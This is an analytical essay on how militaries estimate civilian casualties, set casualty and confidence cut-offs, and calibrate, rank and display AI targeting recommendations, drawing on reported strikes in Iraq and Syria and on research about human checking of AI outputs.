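Analysts work through the questions in up to five levels. At each of the first four, they mark an area around the target in which the risk to civilians would exceed a set threshold. If the area contains nothing civilian, the result is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. Otherwise the result is "high", and they go on to the next level, which uses more detail and puts more restrictions on the attack.

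| Level | What the analysts do |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Look for anything civilian within a single, very cautious distance that covers every non-nuclear weapon |
| 2. General analysis | Repeat the check with a distance for guided weapons |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Repeat it for a particular weapon and way of using it |
| 4. Refined analysis | Take account of how nearby buildings are constructed, and require measures that contain the effects |
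| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimate the number of civilian casualties |

At the first three levels, "low" means that a person standing unprotected in the open just outside the marked area could still be seriously wounded, but the chance is below 10%.

Some targets go to the fifth level whatever the distances show, including buildings that both civilians and the enemy use. There, analysts calculate a figure for each affected building or outdoor area:

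$$\text{casualties} = \frac{\text{affected area in square feet}}{1{,}000} \times \text{people per 1,000 square feet} \times \text{casualty factor}$$

The casualty factor reflects how exposed the people are, and it has only two possible values, 1 and 0.25. Suppose 2,000 square feet of a block of flats lies in the affected area, the population table gives six people per 1,000 square feet at night, and the factor is 0.25. The estimate is 2 × 6 × 0.25, or three casualties. If the daytime density is two people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate for a daytime strike is one. Analysts add up the figures for all the buildings and round up to a whole number. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

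The estimate is proportional to the population figure, so if twice as many people are at home as the table predicts, the estimate should be twice as high. The tables give typical population densities for each kind of building in a region. Analysts can replace them with better information, such as a pattern-of-life study, which records who comes and goes at a place and when. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that planners then relied on old census figures. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), required images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed, although a displaced family can move into an empty house in an afternoon.

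The calculation assumes that weapons work as designed. It excludes secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off fuel or ammunition at the target, and passers-by whom analysts can't predict, such as the cyclist who drew level with the truck in the invented strike. For reasons like these, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against ever presenting the result as a precise "casualty count".

For a fleeting target, an aircrew, a forward observer or an air controller with the troops may make a quick "field" estimate instead, usually by voice. The instruction calls this a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk. The hypothetical strike on the moving launcher might well have had only a field estimate.

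### Casualty cut-off values

Under the 2015 instruction, the casualty estimate also determined who could approve a strike. The rules of engagement set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the number of expected civilian casualties above which a commander needed approval from someone more senior. An estimate above the cut-off was "high" and went into a special review for sensitive targets, unless orders had delegated the decision. An estimate of five casualties was therefore "high" under a cut-off of zero but could be "low" under a cut-off of ten. Even when the estimate fell below the cut-off, the commander still had to judge whether the harm was proportionate.

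Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the idea of setting numerical limits on harm to civilians went back to the first night of the war in Afghanistan, in October 2001. Gersten was running a cell that operated Predator drones, and one of them had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house. A military lawyer refused permission to fire because four people nearby might be civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards but couldn't prove it, and Omar got away. Months later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander could cite them in answer to such an objection. In Gersten's account, the first limits were partly meant to make strikes easier to approve.

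The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2011 the term "cut-off value" was in use, and the number depended on the target. It was 30 for Osama bin Laden but typically zero for a low-level commander. According to a 2017 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, it also varied by region for political reasons. For much of the air campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, most targets had a cut-off of zero. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes an official report on a strike in Hatra, Iraq, that breached this standard. Commanders later gained more latitude. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* reported the change in April 2016, while Defense Daily dates it to the end of that year.

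Gersten, by then a deputy commander in that campaign, sometimes needed a higher limit and telephoned General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, in the middle of the night to ask for one. By Gersten's account, Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's recollection, but it suggests that a cut-off could make officers consult a superior without changing the decision. The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018 but kept the estimates. A spokesman said it had not found the cut-offs "effective or useful". Journalists have since reported that Israel also used casualty limits in its war in Gaza.

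### Adding the chance of a wrong identification

The instruction's first question is whether someone has positively identified the target, and the rest of the method assumes that someone has. The 2015 edition reworded the question to reflect that identification is not mainly the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. This division of labour is reasonable, but one group may produce a confidence score and another a casualty estimate without anyone combining them. Yet according to a footnote in the same instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target.

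Combining them takes one line. Suppose planners expect a strike on a vehicle to kill 0.5 bystanders on average. Four people are in the vehicle, and there is a 0.9 chance that it is the right one. If it is the wrong one, all four are civilians, and the strike would kill them. With $b$ for expected bystander deaths, $c$ for the chance that the identification is right and $n$ for the number of people in the vehicle:

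$$\text{expected civilian deaths} = b + (1 - c) \times n = 0.5 + 0.1 \times 4 = 0.9$$

An estimate that assumes the target is valid gives 0.5 civilian deaths per strike, which leaves out almost half of the expected deaths. Over 100 such strikes, it would predict 50 civilian deaths when the true expectation was 90.

The result depends on whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the label is correct. In the invented calibration table for the launcher software, 84% of the labels with scores above 0.9 were correct. On a road where one vehicle in 50 was a launcher, a score of 0.91 meant about a 17% chance that the vehicle was a launcher.

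| Chance that the identification is right | Expected bystander deaths | Expected deaths from misidentification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| 0.17 | 0.5 | 3.32 | 3.82 |

A calibration error could change who approves the strike. Suppose the local commander may approve strikes with a casualty estimate of up to one, and staff round estimates up, as the instruction requires. Totals of 0.5 and 0.9 both round up to one, so the local commander may decide. A total of 1.14 rounds up to two, so the decision goes to someone more senior.

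The formula also assumes that a correctly identified vehicle carries no civilians. If a fighter is giving a neighbour's child a lift, the child adds 0.9 × 1 to the total, which rises from 0.9 to 1.8. The formula further assumes that the number of bystanders doesn't depend on who is in the vehicle, but a family's car is more likely than a fighter's to stop beside other families.

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan 2021), a New York Times investigation, describes a strike in west Mosul in February 2017. An air-support coordinator had identified a car as a car bomb. It belonged to a couple who were fleeing the fighting with their two children. They had stopped at a junction, where the father got out to greet a friend. The strike killed all four of them and three other civilians. Even a perfect count of the people on the pavement would have missed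 the mother and the infant son on her lap, who both died in the car.

A combined total cannot replace the two separate figures. If a man is walking alone on an empty road and there is an even chance that he is a fighter, expected civilian deaths are 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This is lower than for the vehicle, but there is an even chance that the strike will kill a civilian it was aimed at. The principle of distinction forbids forces from weighing that doubt against military advantage. Doubt about identity also reduces the advantage, because a strike on the wrong vehicle achieves nothing.

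### How estimates compare with what happened

Engineers check a confidence score by comparing it with the share of correct labels. Casualty estimates could be checked in a similar way, by comparing the total casualties predicted across many strikes with the number of people actually killed or hurt. *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article co-written by the researcher Larry Lewis, states that the formal American process "has never been calibrated with real world data". Lewis had worked on a 2010 study for the Joint Staff that recommended such a check. The article notes that the check might also find overestimates, and correcting those would give commanders more freedom to act.

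A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimation tool, because many things influence casualties, including the enemy's actions. Lewis strongly disagreed and said that predicted and actual outcomes visibly differed. The spokesman's objection seems to apply to measuring how many lives a tool has saved, which does require isolating its effect. Checking whether its forecasts came true requires only the forecasts and reliable counts of the victims.

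Reliable counts are scarce. Garlasco said that the Pentagon had not compared predicted with actual deaths in the more than 20 years he had worked on the subject. Khan's investigation comes closest to an outside check. The newspaper obtained 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of these reports credible. Reporters visited the sites of 60 of the credible cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed.

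In several of the deadliest strikes, planners had expected few or no civilians to be present.

| Strike | What planners expected | What investigators found | What planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawija, June 2015 | No civilian deaths | As many as 70 dead, according to the military | A large secondary explosion, and displaced families living nearby |
| Tokhar, July 2016 | No civilians present | 7 to 24 dead according to the military, more than 120 according to Khan | Villagers sheltering in houses that planners took for enemy staging areas |
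| East Mosul, January 2017 | No civilian casualties | 16 dead | The "headquarters" was three family homes |
| West Mosul, March 2017 | Low probability of civilians in the building | At least 103 dead, according to the military | People inside, and explosives |

The Hawija estimate is the most troubling, because the planners had time and used the formal method. The target was a car-bomb factory, and the Dutch air force, which was to carry out the strike, accepted only missions with an expected civilian toll of zero. The planners kept changing the weapons until the model produced that number. The method didn't cover secondary explosions, even though one was obviously likely at a car-bomb factory.

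The military's records and the reporters' findings also differed on the causes of civilian harm. Misidentification figured in 4% of the recorded cases but was a major factor in 17% of the incidents at the sites reporters visited, where it accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Failure to detect civilians figured in about a fifth of the recorded cases. At the visited sites, it was a factor in 37% of the credible cases and nearly three-quarters of all deaths and injuries. These shares overlap because one strike can have several causes. The reporters' figures come from a few dozen places where they could find survivors, which may not be typical.

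Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, replied that "even with the best technology in the world, mistakes do happen". Urban said that the military investigates every credible report, that ISIS fighters hid among civilians and used them as shields, and that investigators often couldn't visit sites in hostile territory. He agreed that confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs, was "a real concern". Inkstick's *Deep Dive* recounts that in 2022 Austin, by then Defense Secretary, ordered new measures to reduce and investigate civilian harm.

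None of this gives an overall error rate. The archive contains only strikes after which someone reported civilian casualties, so it normally leaves out strikes that harmed nobody, as predicted. The American-led campaigns in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan involved more than 50,000 airstrikes, and the estimates may have been right for most of them. But the archive also misses harm that nobody reported. Official tolls are probably too low, partly because nobody can see inside the buildings that a strike has destroyed, as Lewis explains in an interview in PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*. The same blind spot affects both the forecast and the later count, so a bad estimate can appear correct. After the East Mosul strike, for example, the military reviewed 82 seconds of video and dismissed the report of deaths. It acknowledged the casualties more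 than three years later.

### What AI might add

Much of the calculation is already automated. According to a 2019 U.S. Air Force document cited by Defense Daily, American forces must use a program called DCiDE to analyse collateral damage from conventional weapons. DCiDE has since become part of a newer targeting program, DIEE. Central Command stressed that trained analysts make the assessment and that such programs need their direct input. Public descriptions of these programs mention measuring and calculating, but don't indicate that they learn from data. The Pentagon has published nothing about how accurate they are.

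The least certain input is the number of people present, and AI might improve this estimate in three ways. The simplest would be to review more video than analysts have time for. Khan found many cases in which civilians were visible in the footage but went unnoticed or unmentioned before the strike. In Ramadi in 2015, operators saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Reviewers who later watched the video on a large high-definition screen concluded that the object was a child. Software that flagged a possible child for a second look could have helped.

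A program that counts people in video would help much less where the camera recorded nothing useful. Some checks for civilians lasted as little as 11 seconds, and many victims were indoors or under an awning. Families slept through the day during Ramadan or gathered in one house for safety. Eleven seconds of video with no people in view is very little evidence about who is inside, so a reasonable estimate would be a wide range, perhaps "0 to 15 people", instead of zero.

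A second possibility is to estimate occupancy from other data. Garlasco described working with an American university on tools for the Pentagon that would combine mobile-phone data to show when people were in an area. Such tools might have revealed that families had moved into the industrial district of Hawija, which an old census could not. But small children don't carry phones, networks fail in wartime, and people who fear surveillance switch their phones off, so the tools could undercount civilians, especially where people are most frightened.

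Software could also update maps by comparing recent satellite images with older ones and marking new tents, repaired roofs or parked cars. No published test appears to compare either these updates or phone-based occupancy estimates with the number of people later found at a strike site, so both methods are best treated as proposals.

Researchers have also proposed using AI in the proportionality assessment itself. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a planner and an AI assistant considering an attack on an air-defence network in a coastal city that could also disrupt hospital communications. The assistant supplied forecasts with confidence bounds. The balance between military advantage and civilian harm stayed slightly positive for the first half-hour of simulated planning, then broke down because trust in the assistant collapsed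 under high uncertainty. The experiment had no human participants and no working AI system. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values for quantities such as trust and expertise and calculated the rest with equations, so the experiment didn't test whether software would forecast harm accurately.

Training a model to predict casualties requires records of actual casualties. The Pentagon counts a case in its annual report (Department of War, 2026) only if it judges that civilian casualties were "more likely than not". If ten separate cases each had a 40% chance of being real, about four would be real, but the official count would be zero. A model trained on such records would tend to predict too little harm, yet would look accurate when tested against the same records.

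### The dispute over numbers

Proportionality has no numerical threshold, so it remains a matter of judgement, and some legal scholars argue that numbers distort this judgement even when they are correct. Once a headquarters has set a limit of ten civilian casualties, an estimate of nine can look acceptable, and staff may stop looking for ways to reduce it to four. Casualty estimates also leave out harm that is harder to count, such as the later deaths of patients because a strike cut the power to a hospital, or the loss of families' homes. American forces had a similar problem in Vietnam, where a computerised system scored government control of villages using subjective and sometimes manipulated reports.

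Hawija is strong evidence for this argument, since a rule requiring an estimate of zero civilian harm led to an estimate of zero on paper. Lewis made a related point to Khan, that the military uses precise weapons and elaborate procedures to make attacks it would once have ruled out, rather than to reduce the risk to civilians.

Some officers object that fixed limits on civilian casualties are too restrictive. Gersten thinks they take split-second decisions away from the commanders trained to make them. David Deptula, a retired U.S. Air Force general, told Defense Daily that a limit of zero is far stricter than the law requires and gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities.

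Supporters of cut-off values reply that commanders who never see a number may not think about civilians at all. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called the values a "forcing mechanism" for discussing civilian harm. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less civilian harm. The link is plausible but hard to isolate, because commanders tend to ask for higher limits when the fighting moves into crowded cities, where more civilians would die under any rule.

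The west Mosul strike of March 2017 is a better argument for quantifying. Two snipers were firing on Iraqi troops, and because the situation was urgent and civilians were thought unlikely to be present, planners did not make even an informal estimate for the building just before the strike. Defense Daily reports that the investigating officer concluded the general who approved the strike would have refused if he had known how many civilians were inside. An estimate based on the same poor information might also have been wrong, but someone would have had to ask how many people could be sheltering there. Others can also check a written forecast later, which is much harder with an unrecorded judgement that the risk seemed acceptable.

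Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* warns that the scale and pace of a larger war, and an enemy able to corrupt the information behind decisions, would affect efforts to limit civilian harm. In such a war, staff would have less time for each estimate and more reason to accept whatever number the software gave them.

In 2018 the Pentagon dropped the cut-offs but kept the estimates. This removes the anchor and still gives the commander a forecast. Woods said he might have been more relaxed about the change if the estimates had been calibrated and commanders had learned from their errors. Without that feedback, a commander has no set limit and no good reason to trust the estimate.

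## Turning estimates into cut-offs, rankings and levels of human checking

A confidence score or a casualty estimate can affect a strike only after somebody has set a cut-off for it. American commanders used to set the cut-off for civilian casualties openly. The cut-off for confidence scores can be built into the software, so that the system recommends a target or skips a check when a score is above it.

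### The value judgement in a cut-off

Suppose software has to decide whether to recommend an object for attack. Let $p$ be the chance that the object is a real target, $W$ the cost of a wrongful recommendation and $M$ the cost of missing a real target. Recommending the object has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$, and leaving it out has an expected cost of $pM$. The two are equal at the cut-off:

$$p^* = \frac{W}{W + M}$$

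Above $p^*$, recommending costs less. If a wrongful recommendation counts 19 times as heavily as a missed target, the cut-off is 19/20, or 0.95.

Correct decisions can have bad effects too. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting an irregular heartbeat, subtracts these effects in its version of the formula. If a strike on the right target would also harm bystanders, and that harm is valued at 0.5, $M$ falls from 1 to 0.5 and the cut-off rises to 19/19.5, or about 0.97. A casualty estimate should therefore affect the level of confidence required in the target's identity.

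The formula also works backwards, so any cut-off implies a weighting, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

| Cut-off | Missed targets that count as much as one wrongful recommendation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Doctors have used this kind of rule since the 1970s. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) cites an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug when a patient's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. Under the formula, that cut-off implies a missed cancer is about 59 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription. The arithmetic is the same for rocket launchers, but the cut-offs differ because people value the outcomes differently. Philosophers of science call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk",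 and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that weighing such risks "inevitably involves value judgments".

The formula puts a civilian's life and an escaped launcher on the same scale, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction. It is easier to defend as a rule for choosing what an analyst should look at next than for choosing whom to attack. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects a single threshold of certainty for attacks, partly because it doesn't match how armed forces decide.

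*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) describes the trade-off in setting a cut-off for software that looks for members of an armed group. The example draws on press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly proposed people whose rating exceeded a set cut-off. Suppose that someone who shows every feature on a list has a 99% probability of being a member, but only half of the members show every feature. Requiring every feature would miss half of the members. Accepting people who show 90% of the features would find more members but wrongly flag more civilians. Wolf argues that a commander has to quantify both effects and balance them.

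A rule's average accuracy can mislead a commander who is choosing a cut-off. If the group has 1,000 members, the strict rule flags 500 of them and about five civilians. Suppose a looser rule flags 800 members and is right 90% of the time, so it also flags about 89 civilians. The choice between the two rules affects the people whom the looser rule adds, about 300 members and 84 civilians. The looser rule is right about only 78% of these people, compared with 90% of everyone it flags.

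### Who sets the weights

Wolf gives the choice of cut-off to the commander, but other people may have made it earlier. *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023) studied an American army corps that was using commercial software to find targets. The government owned the data but not the algorithm, which it could not access directly. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) took an imaginary targeting program through the Pentagon's process for buying software and found that the process required no dedicated document on human oversight, so each program has to add its own. A cut-off could therefore reach a headquarters without any record of who chose it or why.

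The cut-off may also depend on a guess about how many mistakes human reviewers will catch. Suppose designers treat a wrongful strike as 190 times as bad as a missed target and expect reviewers to catch 90% of wrongful recommendations. Each wrongful recommendation is then, on average, 19 times as bad as a missed target, and the cut-off is 0.95. If reviewers catch only half, it is 95 times as bad and the cut-off should be about 0.99. Designers who overestimate the reviewers will set the cut-off too low and send them more wrongful recommendations.

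The authoriser may not see the cut-off or the weighting behind it. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a hypothetical officer with 90 seconds to authorise a strike. The recommendation comes from an allied country's model, which the officer cannot fully audit, with a confidence of 0.94. The officer can infer from this score that any cut-off was no higher than 0.94. The implied weighting would be about 16 to 1 at a cut-off of 0.94, but 1 to 1 at 0.5.

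One cut-off is also unlikely to suit every target, because a mistake beside a school does more harm than one in an empty desert. Dominitz and Manski criticise fixed, conventional cut-offs for this reason, and they show that the theoretically correct cut-off can be a poor choice when the prediction model is wrong. In some of their simulations, though, a cut-off chosen to suit a flawed model compensated for most of the model's faults. Calibration makes such adjustments easier because, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains, engineers with calibrated scores know how far to move the cut-off when the harm from errors changes.

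### The price of a human check

Software can also hand the case to a person. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out when this is worthwhile in medicine, assuming that each review has a fixed cost $C$ and that reviewers never make mistakes. The software should reject a case if $p$ is below $C/M$, accept it if $p$ is above $1 - C/W$, and send it to a person if $p$ is in between.

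With $W$ at 19, $M$ at 1 and a review cost of 0.2, people would check every object that scored between 0.20 and 0.99. If the review cost rose to 0.5, they would check only those between 0.50 and 0.97. At a review cost of 0.95, the band disappears and the software decides every case. In war, much of the review cost is the chance that the target moves or fires during the review, so the same formula can justify human checking in quiet periods but not in a crisis. Reviews are also less useful than the formula assumes if reviewers make mistakes, which would narrow the band further.

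These uses of confidence estimates all depend on calibration. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested programs that interpret requests to a digital assistant, counting each wrong automatic action as equal to ten human reviews. With that weighting, the formula sets the cut-off for acting without review at 0.9. For a well-calibrated program, errors and reviews together averaged the equivalent of about a quarter of a review per request. For a badly calibrated one, the average was 0.99, barely better than reviewing every request. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.79.

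The cut-off became harder to trust when wrong actions were given more weight. When a wrong action was treated as being as bad as 100 reviews, the cut-off rose to 0.99, and in 29% of the test runs for one program, fewer than 99% of the answers above it were correct. Errors are so rare at such high scores that engineers have little evidence for checking whether the scores are accurate.

### A controller for human involvement

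The simplest form of the controller that Lowrance and colleagues propose takes two inputs: the AI's confidence, from 0 to 100, and the commander's risk tolerance, which the commander sets with a dial. They expect commanders to choose a cautious setting in a city full of civilians and a bolder one in a battle over open ground, or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. They chose a dial because commanders would find it hard to express their risk tolerance as a confidence threshold.

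The controller uses fuzzy logic to sort each input into low, moderate or high. Fuzzy logic allows a number to belong partly to two categories, so a tiny change in a score doesn't abruptly change how the system handles the target. In the worked example, a risk tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high.

Nine rules then assign each combination a minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1) level of human involvement. Three of the rules are in the paper's text, and the other six are only in a diagram. The values with asterisks below are assumptions, based on the principle that higher confidence or higher tolerance never increases human involvement.

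| | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 1 | 1* | 0.5* |
| Moderate confidence | 1* | 0.5 | 0* |
| High confidence | 0.5* | 0* | 0 |

In the example, four rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller averages them:

$$0.25 \times (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5$$

A result below 0.25 means minimum human involvement and a result above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets moderate involvement. Any other assumed values that follow the same principle would also give a result between 0.25 and 0.75, and therefore the same level of involvement.

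Under maximum involvement, a person verifies the output of every step. Under minimum involvement, software carries out every step up to the final authorisation. Moderate involvement is like the minimum, except that a person inspects any output that misses a strict limit. Pfaff and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring confidence above 95% and a likelihood of unintended consequences below 5%. The target in the example, with a confidence of 66, would fail the first limit, so a person would have to inspect the identification. At all three levels, an officer such as the targeting officer makes the final decision.

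### What the controller would change

Lowrance and colleagues presented a concept and left experiments to future work. Pfaff and colleagues observed three of the corps's exercises and judged that its AI-assisted process made no more errors than human teams, and perhaps fewer. But people confirmed the targets in those exercises, so the result is weak evidence of how a controller that removed some of that confirmation would perform.

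Raising the risk tolerance dial can remove much of the human checking. In the invented strike, the launcher had a score of 0.91, which would probably count as fully high. Under the rules in the table, a risk tolerance of 20 would lead to moderate involvement, and an analyst would inspect the launcher because 0.91 is below 0.95. At a tolerance of 50, the launcher would go straight to the authoriser, who would be the first person to look at it.

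At the highest risk tolerance, a target with a confidence of 70 would also get minimum involvement, even if the assumed rule for moderate confidence were stricter. Even with perfect calibration, three in ten such targets would be misidentified when they reached the authoriser. An overconfident classifier would make the problem worse, because many of its mistakes would get high scores and therefore the fewest checks. Lowrance and colleagues chose their categories only to illustrate the method, and a real system could use stricter ones.

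Pfaff and colleagues suggest a way to detect overconfidence. If the software is calibrated, analysts should overturn about 20% of the identifications that it scores at 80%, and a very different rate should be investigated. This is a sensible test, although a low rate could also mean that the analysts have stopped looking carefully. The test also requires analysts to review a sample of the targets that they would not otherwise check.

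Lowrance and colleagues also suggest that a program could replace the nine rules and learn from whether people corrected its past decisions. Such a program would count an unnoticed mistake as a success, and it could learn to request fewer checks from people who seldom object.

It is also unclear whose risk "risk tolerance" refers to. Pfaff and colleagues describe three aims that compete in any attack: defeating the enemy, protecting one's own troops and sparing civilians. A commander whose troops are about to be overrun may raise the risk tolerance to protect them, and civilians nearby then bear part of the extra risk of misidentification. The setting will probably also stay the same for some time while the targets change. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of software that gives an 80% probability that an object is a tank. The 20% chance of error matters much more where school buses are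 on the roads, so they advise a lower risk tolerance there. But a single setting for a whole area can't distinguish a road with school buses from an empty one beside it. Lowrance and colleagues say that designers could add more inputs, and the likelihood of civilian harm for each target would be an obvious one.

The dial has an advantage over a cut-off buried in the software, because it makes a known commander responsible for the amount of risk. But a different officer may authorise the strike. The description of the final review includes the targeting information and the AI's recommendations, but not the dial setting or the checks skipped for that target. An officer who assumed an analyst had already confirmed the launcher would have less reason to examine it.

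Removing the analysts also means that the officer receives more wrong targets. Suppose that software makes 1,000 detections, of which 84% are correct, and that analysts would reject 90% of the errors and none of the real targets. With the analysts, the officer receives 856 targets, 16 of them wrong. Without them, the officer receives 1,000 targets, 160 of them wrong. The workload grows by 17%, while the number of errors grows tenfold. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), a report from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that overreliance on decision support is a particular danger in extreme situations when risk tolerance is high. The controller would depend most on the final check in those situations.

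Lowrance and colleagues reply that checking every detection would create a queue. If a satellite pass produces 2,000 detections at once and 20 analysts take two minutes over each, the last checks finish three hours and 20 minutes later. Under such pressure, analysts who are required to check everything may check badly. This is a good argument for deciding in advance which checks to drop, but a weaker one for using the confidence score to decide, because mistakes about unfamiliar objects can also get high scores.

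The Cove's article proposes that a second officer approve any AI-recommended strike above a set threshold, such as a category of collateral damage estimate. This would add checks where the expected harm is greatest and delay relatively few strikes. But the threshold is another cut-off that depends on another estimate. Before the Hawija strike in 2015, the estimate was zero civilian deaths, so the rule would not have required a second officer.

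### Rankings and the triage trap

When there are too many targets to examine, software can also rank them. A simple method is to multiply the chance that an object is a real target by a number for its military importance. In an invented example, a launcher with a chance of 0.6 and an importance of 10 scores 6, while a supply truck with a chance of 0.95 and an importance of 4 scores 3.8. The launcher ranks higher even though it is much less likely to be a real target. Setting the importance values involves the same kind of judgement as setting the weights in a cut-off.

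A ranking can also create a cut-off by accident. If a screen has room for ten targets, it won't show the eleventh, however strong the evidence for it is. On a quiet day, the tenth may be a very weak candidate, listed only because the software found nothing better. An officer used to seeing strong candidates in tenth place could easily overlook the difference.

Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* that such filtering can take a decision away from a commander who still formally makes it. Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software shows a single "best" target, which the commander can only approve or refuse. The missing alternatives could be other targets, other explanations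 of the same object, or options such as continuing to watch. For the launcher beside the barn, the missing explanation would be "cargo truck, 0.07".

The two problems need different remedies. Teaching officers to be sceptical of recommendations may help with automation bias, but sceptical officers still don't know what the software left out. In the 2003 Patriot incidents, crews contributed to shooting down two friendly aircraft. Talbert classes these incidents as a failure to weigh evidence, because the crews had observations that contradicted the system.

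Talbert's example of filtering comes from a training exercise in which software monitored a hotel's cameras for a role-player. The man left by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. The software gave that camera a low priority and promoted more confident matches from others. After another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert offers this only as an illustration, and it can't show how often filtering hides something important. The analyst could correct the error because the footage still existed and an independent sensor had given a reason to look at it.

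Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. Other proposals include asking the authoriser for a one-sentence reason for each strike and having different people find the target and authorise the attack. American practice usually separates these roles already, but the controller's minimum level would remove the analyst who finds the target. Talbert accepts that some of these safeguards would be impractical in missile defence, where seconds matter, and that people under pressure will find ways around them or treat them as a formality.

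Human staffs have always filtered options too, and no commander sees everything that an intelligence section discards. But a commander can ask a staff officer what other options were considered. Software could make this easier, because it can keep a record of every object it rejected or ranked too low to display. Lowrance and colleagues want analysts to spot-check images. Those analysts could also review a random sample of the rejected objects. If they looked at 300 and found 15 real launchers, the commander would know that about one in 20 rejected objects was a launcher.

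## How confidence is shown to the operator

Before the authoriser sees a target, software may have scored it, ranked it and dropped the alternatives. The authoriser knows about that work only through the display, and designers can present the same confidence estimate in several ways.

### Seven ways to show 0.91

The table shows how a screen might present the launcher beside the barn in the invented strike.

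| Display | Example | What the operator learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.91 | How the score compares with other scores | Whether 0.91 means a 91% chance |
| Coloured band | Green, for scores above 0.9 | That the score is above a line | How far above it |
| Words | "Probable launcher" | A rough level of confidence | What chance the designers meant by "probable" |
| Range | 0.75 to 0.95 | That the estimate is itself uncertain | How often the truth falls outside the range |
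| Reasons | Long tubes on the truck bed, radio traffic nearby | Which evidence to check | Evidence against the label |
| Competing hypotheses | Launcher 0.91, cargo truck 0.07, bus 0.02 | Which alternative to rule out | Anything not on the list, such as a combine harvester |
| Warning | "Unlike the training images" | That the score may mean little | What the object is |

A coloured band has the same problem as a cut-off. If a band starts at 0.90, scores of 0.89 and 0.91 get different colours for almost the same evidence, while 0.91 and 0.99 get the same colour. If the scores are calibrated, the chance of error is nine times as high at 0.91 as at 0.99.

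Ranges are more informative than single numbers, but people often misread them. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) cites research in which even experts frequently misunderstood simple error bars. It also reports that people understand frequencies, such as "9 out of 10", better than percentages, especially if they are less comfortable with numbers.

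The operator could also learn from a frequency how well the software is calibrated. In the invented calibration table, 84% of the labels that scored above 0.9 were correct, so the screen could show "84 of the last 100 objects with scores like this were launchers". That would be more useful than a score of 0.91, provided someone had checked those 100 objects and they came from similar conditions.

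Reasons and competing hypotheses take longer to read. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, argue that common ways of explaining AI outputs are often poorly suited to time-critical work. Designers can hide the detail until someone asks for it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a military map that can mark doubt about a target's identity with either a written label or a dot that reveals text when the user points at it. The dot keeps the map uncluttered, but a hurried officer may never read the text.

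Software can warn the operator that an object is unfamiliar, but it misses many unfamiliar objects, so an operator who sees no warning can't assume that the object is familiar.

### Telling soldiers how often an aid is wrong

Canadian researchers tested whether people use an aid better when they know how reliable it is. Their aid imitated a device that helps infantry avoid shooting their own side. Bryant (2009) explains in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the research programme, that a unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

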